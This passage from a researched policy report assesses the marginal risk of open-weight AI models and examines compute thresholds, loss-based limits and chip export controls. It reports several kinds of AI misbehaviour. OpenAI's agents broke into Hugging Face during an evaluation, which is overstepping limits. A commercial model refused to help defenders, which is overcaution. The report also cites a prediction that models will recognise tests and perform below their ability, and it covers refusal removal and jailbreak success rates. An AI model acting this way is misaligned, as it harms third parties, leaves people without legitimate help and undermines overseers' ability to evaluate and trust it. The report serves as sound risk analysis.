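4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

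They then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that at least one step was missing or incomplete in six of them. Those six could still be right about the danger, but on their own they didn't show that open-weight models had increased it.

How much harm a downloadable model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model that writes phishing emails adds some harm compared with having no AI, but perhaps almost none if a closed chatbot can write the same emails. Developers can also compare a new model with the open-weight models already available, which usually makes the new one look harmless. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release added much. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success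 by a twentieth of its previous value, fifteen releases would roughly double it.

The table grades the current evidence, with the fourth step in the last column.

| Harm | Evidence that people use AI for it | Evidence that open weights make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Strong | Strong |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | Moderate | Weak |
| Cyberattacks | Strong | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Weak, mostly test results | Weak |

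### Fake sexual images

Before today's AI models, people committed this abuse with Photoshop and then with face-swapping software, and by 2020 a single bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judge the marginal risk of open-weight image models to be considerable. Someone can fine-tune such a model to depict a particular person, and anyone who obtains the fine-tuned model can use it without knowing how to edit pictures. A closed service can block requests for these images, but users of an open-weight model can easily get round its restrictions.

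The evidence is strong because it concerns open-weight models specifically, compares them with the older tools, and includes several real incidents with victims.

Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so controls on powerful chips can't stop the abuse. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more practical to target the specially tuned versions and the sites that spread the images. Puri's example of lasting harm from a small model is DeepNude, a 2019 app that used a lightweight image model to produce fake nude pictures of women. Clones of the app are still in circulation.

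### Fraud and influence campaigns

Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated how much computing power someone would need to run harmful campaigns with small models. He started from well-documented cases, including a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. He broke each campaign down into the text, images and audio it would require, then measured the computation for each item on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Since details such as the length of a post or the resolution of an image were uncertain, he ran the calculation many times with different values.

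One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip would be enough for most of the estimates. Ten V100s could handle more than the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri writes that such a system would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. Neither chip was subject to US export controls.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The Brexit network produced between 50,000 and 100,000 posts. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each needs

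2 × 30 billion × 100 × 100,000 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

An H100 running at only a twentieth of its peak speed would finish in less than four hours.

These figures measure compute rather than success. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, which he accepts is not fully proven. The experiments he cites suggest that the material would at least be convincing. In one, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In two others, people could pick out fake faces or synthetic voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

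In an experiment, though, someone is certain to read the persuasive message. A real influence campaign has to keep its accounts open and get people to notice its posts, and a fraudster has to reach victims and collect the money. Sceptics argue that these are the harder parts, and the Brexit case supports them, because that network operated without a modern language model. It is also hard to know how much such a campaign achieves, and Puri writes only that people think the Brexit one influenced the vote.

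The sceptics' argument is weaker for fraud that depends on personal attention. Writing a separate, well-researched message to each target takes a person a lot of time, but a model can do it at almost no cost. Puri cites a study in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as human experts' emails. Claude 3.5 is a closed model, but several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking based on users' votes.

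We can't yet tell from crime figures how much difference this makes. The FBI put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023 and named generative AI as a key driver, while the security company SlashNext reported that phishing rose by 1,265% in the year after October 2022. Neither number separates the effect of AI from other changes, and investigators rarely disclose which model a criminal used. Good evidence of marginal risk would show that losses rose because of tools that providers of closed models would have refused to supply.

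### Ordinary work needs more computing power

Puri made the same measurements for five common business and research tasks: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. The compute for one biomedical experiment would be enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

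A cloud company therefore can't spot a fraudster by looking for unusually heavy use, and a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the biomedical laboratory first. The comparison depends on which workloads Puri chose. A small firm that transcribes a few calls a day would use much less than a large call centre, and perhaps less than some of the campaigns, which would make legitimate users and fraudsters even harder to tell apart.

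### Biological weapons

OpenAI has made the most thorough public attempt to find the worst that someone could do with an open-weight model. Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals while largely preserving its abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

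OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It had rated o3, a closed model, below that level. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On another set of tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" in either field.

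The study improved on the usual practice of reporting how often a new model refuses harmful requests, since an attacker would remove those refusals. But it relied on written tests, and nobody tried the model's advice in a laboratory. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. However, the researchers didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, an error that would weaken OpenAI's case for release.

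The larger problem is the comparison's age. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open-weight model as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Overall ability isn't the same as skill in biology, but it would be unwise to assume that the best open-weight models are still below the level that worried OpenAI in 2025. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level.

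Sceptics reply that the dangerous information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to get materials and do difficult practical work. But those studies tested much weaker models than today's, and newer tests cover some of that practical work. For one of OpenAI's four tests, biologists with PhDs wrote questions about procedures they had used and that nobody could look up online. The released version of gpt-oss did significantly better on these questions than the other open-weight models did. That weakens the claim that models only repeat what a search engine would find, but it doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work.

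Specialised biological models raise a different concern, because some need very little compute. One H100 running at half its peak speed could do the roughly 10^20 FLOP used to train AlphaFold in less than two and a half days. Puri suggests that someone might be able to design a dangerous pathogen with minimal computing resources, though he didn't measure this. Low training compute makes such a tool cheap to build, but doesn't show that it could design a weapon. Its user would also have to know what to ask for, understand the output, and have a laboratory to make and test the result. These tools would therefore probably help a trained scientist more than a novice, which reduces the number of possible attackers but not the harm each could do.

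### Cyberattacks in 2026

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk of helping criminals find software flaws. They knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used the models this way, and defenders could use the same models to repair their systems first. They stated that they were assuming better models would not drastically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which is harder to assume now.

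*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have used it.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The database grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. The Hacker News reports that in a September 2026 case, a financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

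The counts show that AI is now part of many attacks, but they don't measure how much of the harm comes from open weights. Nobody has named the model used in 170 of the 289 incidents. Only 57 of the incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers, and a rise in reports may partly reflect more people looking. The record probably also undercounts downloaded models, because closed providers can see what their customers do and publish what they find, but no model provider can see what someone does with a model on a private server.

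UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months is based mainly on short exercises, and doing well on those doesn't mean that a model can finish a long attack. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed all of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often got through the early steps but couldn't build on them. This suggests that in mid-2026 it was more useful for assisting people who already knew how to hack than for replacing them.

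GLM-5.3 changed that within three months, because it could build complete attacks on software by itself. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, although it also helps defenders. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, so their comparison of its safeguards with a rival's deserves some caution. Even so, a model with this ability and weak safeguards is better evidence of marginal risk than anything available in 2024. The evidence would be strong if investigators could also identify a group of attacks that succeeded because of the model.

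People who download models can become victims too. Some look for "uncensored" versions, which others have modified to no longer refuse requests. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories found five such models rigged to infect the user's computer. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, but the number of victims is probably lower because some of those downloads came before the attacker added the part that set off the infection.

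### What did GLM-5.2 refuse?

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a safety evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. TechCrunch reported the GLM-5.2 finding in the summer of 2026, and The Next Web repeated it in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

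In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of the ten practical tasks that involved building working attacks without any stated criminal intent. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models.

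The framing of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2 seems to recognise a harmful request when it states a bad intention, but not when the same kind of work looks like professional security research. Any sensible attacker would leave the intention out. But a stricter model would also hinder defenders, who need to do much of the same work.

CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so it measured only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Better refusals would have deterred casual users and people who reached the model through a hosted service, but they would have done little to stop a capable criminal group.

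### Would a closed model have prevented the harm?

Criminals use closed models as well. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from the computers of attackers who were running cloud-based tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a safety non-profit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI and discovered hundreds of techniques that defeat their safeguards across many kinds of request. Such techniques are known as "universal jailbreaks".

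A fair estimate of the marginal risk of open weights therefore has to compare them with closed models as they are, including the failures of their safeguards. The added risk is smaller than it would be if closed models were perfectly guarded, but it isn't zero, because closed providers can still fix jailbreaks and ban criminals. Puri expects such bans to push more attackers towards models they can run offline. That is plausible but would be hard to observe, because providers can't monitor offline use, which is also why it would appeal to attackers.

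In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This was the year's best-known AI attack, and it doesn't fit the usual argument about open weights, because the agents belonged to a closed developer and the defenders ended up relying on an open-weight model. Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) explains that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but this failed because it meant sending them large amounts of real attack data. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help.

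Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but the case shows that strict safeguards can block defenders when they most need help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one such attack could stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their defenses within a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. They can both be right, about different targets. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during the crisis, but few hospitals have such staff.

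## Why do compute thresholds miss some capable models, and can they be repaired?

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, but developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply. A lower threshold that covered only large developers would catch many of the models now missed, with little burden on small developers. It would help much less with distilled, fine-tuned and specialised models, which need very little training compute of their own.

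### What the laws say

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of business users.

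California's SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold and adds a test of company size. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. Developers of such models have extra duties if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow the same pattern.

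| | Compute test | Company test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
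| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to reduce opposition. They raised the revenue threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly's privacy committee. Every frontier developer must still report incidents, whatever its revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois, and all three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

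### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look. Compute suits this purpose because it roughly tracks ability and developers know the amount before training begins. Heim and Koessler think the safety measures a developer must take should be decided only after tests of the model itself, not by compute alone.

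Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold protects small developers from regulation. The table estimates the cost of reaching various thresholds with H100 chips rented at $2 an hour each and running at half their peak speed. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 56,000 | $110,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 560,000 | $1.1 million |
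| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | $110 million |

A company that can spend $110 million on one training run can also afford a compliance team. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP means that university groups, which can't afford one, don't need one. Without a threshold, a law that required every developer to assess catastrophic risks would weigh most heavily on the developers least able to pay, even though most of their models would pose no such risk.

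Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments have adopted are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and small models regularly outperform much larger ones. She thinks policymakers who rely on a fixed threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

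Both sides agree that compute is an imperfect measure. Heim and Koessler reply that later checks can correct the filter's mistakes. Testers can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but nobody has a duty to test a dangerous model that stays below it. In the EU, the Commission can still add such a model. California's law has no equivalent, so its threshold defines a frontier model instead of serving as a first filter.

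### How capable models stay below the threshold

Efficiency gains are the most general problem. If a model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, another developer could match it after a year without crossing California's threshold. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, another developer could do so in less than five months.

Anthropic's disclosure shows that efficiency gains have already brought some frontier models under the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives the company's record of pre-training loss and a statement about its training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that most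 of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. In Nesov's hypothetical example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods that arrived in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now train an equally good model with 10^26 FLOP.

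A Claude model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model under California law, however capable it is. SB 53 therefore does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report before releasing it, even if a larger model makes the company a frontier developer. This gap may already have mattered. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

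Reasoning makes a model more capable but may add little to its compute count. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. California and the EU count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not for inference, so longer reasoning or repeated attempts after release don't change the official figure.

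In distillation, most of the compute goes into training the teacher, the model whose outputs train the student, and the teacher may be another company's. The final training of the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 60,000 times less than the EU threshold. The Commission's rule on counting synthetic data helps when a company distils its own models, but a company that distils a rival's model has no reliable figure for the teacher's training compute and doesn't have to add it. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That version would still have missed DeepSeek's student, whose final training cost perhaps $200 at $2 per chip-hour.

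Fine-tuning raises the problem of who is responsible for the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP, and removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. California's law, too, covers only developers who use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass its threshold. The original developer has duties under both laws but can't control downloaded copies.

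A threshold low enough to cover small fine-tuning runs would also catch thousands of harmless projects. Adapting a model to Amharic or to medicine may take as much compute as adapting it to help hackers. A rule that treats these projects alike would place the largest burden on the people for whom open weights are most useful.

Specialised models fall even further below the thresholds. AlphaFold's 10^20 FLOP is a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of the US executive order's threshold for biological models. The order was the only one of these rules to set a separate threshold for such models. California's law and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a tool that handles only proteins would fall outside them even if its developer used far more compute, and lowering the general threshold would not change that. A government worried about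 biological design tools needs a rule written for them, perhaps one that lists the functions or training data that cause concern.

A developer can also evade a threshold by leaving out some of its training runs or, as Ansari warns, by splitting the work between places that report separately.

### Lowering the number

The simplest repair is McCandlish's proposal to lower the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

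The burden on small developers depends on how the rule defines "large". A flat threshold of 10^25 operations would cover any developer that can spend about $11 million on chips, which includes many start-ups and some publicly funded research groups. If the duties apply only to companies with $500 million in revenue, most of those groups would be exempt. Large companies would have to assess more models, including some well behind the frontier, but they already test most of their products.

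Lowering the threshold would also help only for a limited time. Suppose a frontier model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it fell 3-fold each year, a developer could do so with less than 10^25 FLOP after about eighteen months. If it fell 16-fold each year, this would take about seven months. The EU has used 10^25 from the start, so its law probably covers many of the Claude models that California's misses, but it faces the same problem later.

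### Changing the number over time

To keep covering models with the same ability, a threshold has to fall each year by the same factor, g, as the compute needed to reach that ability. If the threshold is 10^25 today and g is 3, it falls to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, and a training run that size would cost about $1.2 million at today's chip prices. If g is 16, it falls to 3.9 × 10^22 and the run would cost about $44,000. A rule aimed at a handful of companies could therefore apply to an ordinary university laboratory within two years.

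Some experts want to raise the threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the compute that developers used for that year's models. Either approach would keep the burden on the leading developers as training runs grow, and fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models of the day. But a dangerous ability is still dangerous after newer models overtake the ones that have it. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the case for raising the threshold, because 10^26 would have excluded most of the year's Claude models.

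*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide when to lower a compute threshold. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and record the smallest amount of compute that reached each level of capability. When a new model reached the same level with less compute, they would lower the threshold, leaving a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to use compute thresholds to halt very large training runs, but the method would work equally well for a reporting rule.

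Adjustments to the threshold could be erratic. A regulator that compared only Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B would have cut the threshold tenfold in under eight months. Comparing many models would reduce the error.

Someone also needs the legal power to update the threshold quickly. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the AI Act's threshold by itself, though Ansari notes that it contains no automatic formula. In California, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires a state agency to recommend updates each year, and the legislature must pass them before they take effect. At the faster rates of progress, a threshold could be ten times too high before a bill passed. Frequent changes are themselves a burden for small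 developers, though, because a training run could be exempt when it starts and regulated by the time it ends.

### Covering companies instead of models

A rule that applies to companies avoids much of the need to count compute. If Anthropic is large enough, the law can cover all its advanced models, including those it trains with less than 10^26 FLOP and those it uses only internally. The company stays covered even if better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. This seems the most dependable way to cover today's leading developers, and it imposes no costs on small ones.

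Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already report it, but a laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists other signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a requirement about the capability of the company's systems. Such a requirement is necessary because a large retailer or bank could earn $500 million from products that use AI without training a powerful model.

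Size tests fail when a small company builds a dangerous model. *California SB 53* (2025) relies on a compute threshold and a revenue test, but the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A company test also doesn't cover an anonymous group that fine-tunes a downloaded model.

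These choices can be hard to correct later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state is already considering much wider coverage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 announcement, presents recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Taken literally, this would remove the protection that thresholds give small developers. A start-up that trains a model to sort invoices poses almost none of the risks that prompted the proposal, so California would need to make the standards very light for most companies or keep a size test for the demanding requirements.

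### Testing what a model can do

Direct tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. A tester can find a dangerous ability in a distilled, fine-tuned or highly efficient model without knowing how much compute anyone used. Tests can also clear a large model that is harmless.

Capability tests cannot be run until a model exists. By then the developer has spent the money to train it, and someone may already have stolen the weights or used the model internally. Al Ramiah and colleagues raise another objection, that tests can find only the dangers their designers thought of. They therefore prefer compute as the main trigger and would use tests to adjust it.

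The tests are also becoming harder to trust. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that the next generation of models will more often recognise when someone is evaluating or training them, and that the main methods for auditing their alignment will get worse. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If it performs below its real ability, a capability rule will miss it just as a compute threshold would.

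The cost to small developers depends heavily on the type of test. At UK AISI's prices, ten full attempts by GLM-5.2 at the simulated company network would cost about $460, although someone has to build the network first. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, was far more demanding. Many people who fine-tune open models could afford the first kind of test, but very few could afford the second.

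Governments can pay for the expensive part of testing, as Britain and the United States did for Kimi K3. Ansari describes Britain's system as voluntary and says this avoids the problem of an outdated threshold, but it works only as long as developers agree to take part. A compulsory system could require cheap screening tests for any general-purpose model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, and a public institute could run deeper tests on those that scored highly. Developers of smaller models would be exempt unless they distilled or fine-tuned a model that had already scored highly in screening. That condition would be difficult to enforce against anonymous developers, but responsible companies would at least know when they had to ask for a test.

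### Using pre-training loss

A newer proposal measures how well a model predicts text. After pre-training, a tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN]

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss "log-perplexity". If the loss is 0.69, the perplexity is about 2, and the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

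Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers use this measure to agree on "common limits". They would promise not to train beyond a set level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Such a limit would be stricter than a legal threshold, which only adds duties, but a legislator could use the same number to trigger testing or reporting.

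A limit based on loss would still catch a better-trained model that used less compute, because loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better algorithms. One person quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says loss is a better guide than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

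Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. According to trends fitted by Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's log-perplexity was falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Models would take eleven months to pass through the range at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the newer one. Regulators would therefore have to agree on the milestones well before a model came near the limit.

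Companies' losses are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.77 and 0.59, and only the second would seem to have passed Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this particular problem if everyone uses the same text.

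In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could provide that shared text fairly easily. They are more worried about cheating. A developer could train a model never to produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but detecting subtler ones might require inspecting the company's data and training code closely, or training the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

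Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, which by definition leaves out reinforcement learning. This explains how GPT-4o and o3 could have nearly the same loss but such different abilities. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pre-training would encourage laboratories to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for further post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

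Anthropic also points out that companies could use the delay to improve their training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that nobody has yet used at full scale. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to where it would otherwise have been. Someone could also steal the discoveries before then. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit because even a temporary delay gives researchers more time, but they would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pre-training.

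Loss is a poor measure of capability for the smaller models that compute thresholds miss. It doesn't reflect later fine-tuning or longer reasoning, and a protein model's loss can't be compared with a language model's loss on text. A small model distilled from a strong reasoner may do well on mathematics even though it predicts ordinary text badly.

This measure is, however, by far the cheapest for small developers. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 100 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about eight hours on one H100 at half its peak speed, which costs $16 at $2 an hour. A limit set at the frontier would not restrict small developers at first, because their models would be well below it. But the efficiency gains that make a compute threshold outdated would also bring more developers to the limit every year. An agreement between a few leading laboratories would eventually have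 to include many companies that had no part in negotiating it.

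## How long can control of chips and data centres hold back dangerous models?

Governments could probably monitor the largest training runs for a few months to a few years, depending mainly on how fast the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. They would have longer if they tracked chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Neither approach does much to control a model whose weights are already public, because running it takes only a few chips.

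A legal threshold relies on developers to count and report their own operations, while physical controls act on the hardware. Governments can limit who buys chips, keep a register of large clusters, or send inspectors to check how the chips are being used. These controls can stop a developer who ignores the law, but only while the necessary machines are large, scarce and hard to replace.

### Limiting who gets the chips

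The US both loosened and tightened its export policy towards China in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that in January the government stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include capping shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of what US customers receive. A laboratory must also test every shipment, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users.

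Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Thailand, which left a large gap in the controls. The November rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes" of compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

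The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a broader rule from the Biden years, but it took no action until November 2026. In the meantime, AsiaOne reports, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The new rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. The same kinds of chip can train a language model, so someone has to check what the exempted chips are used for.

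### Finding and checking clusters

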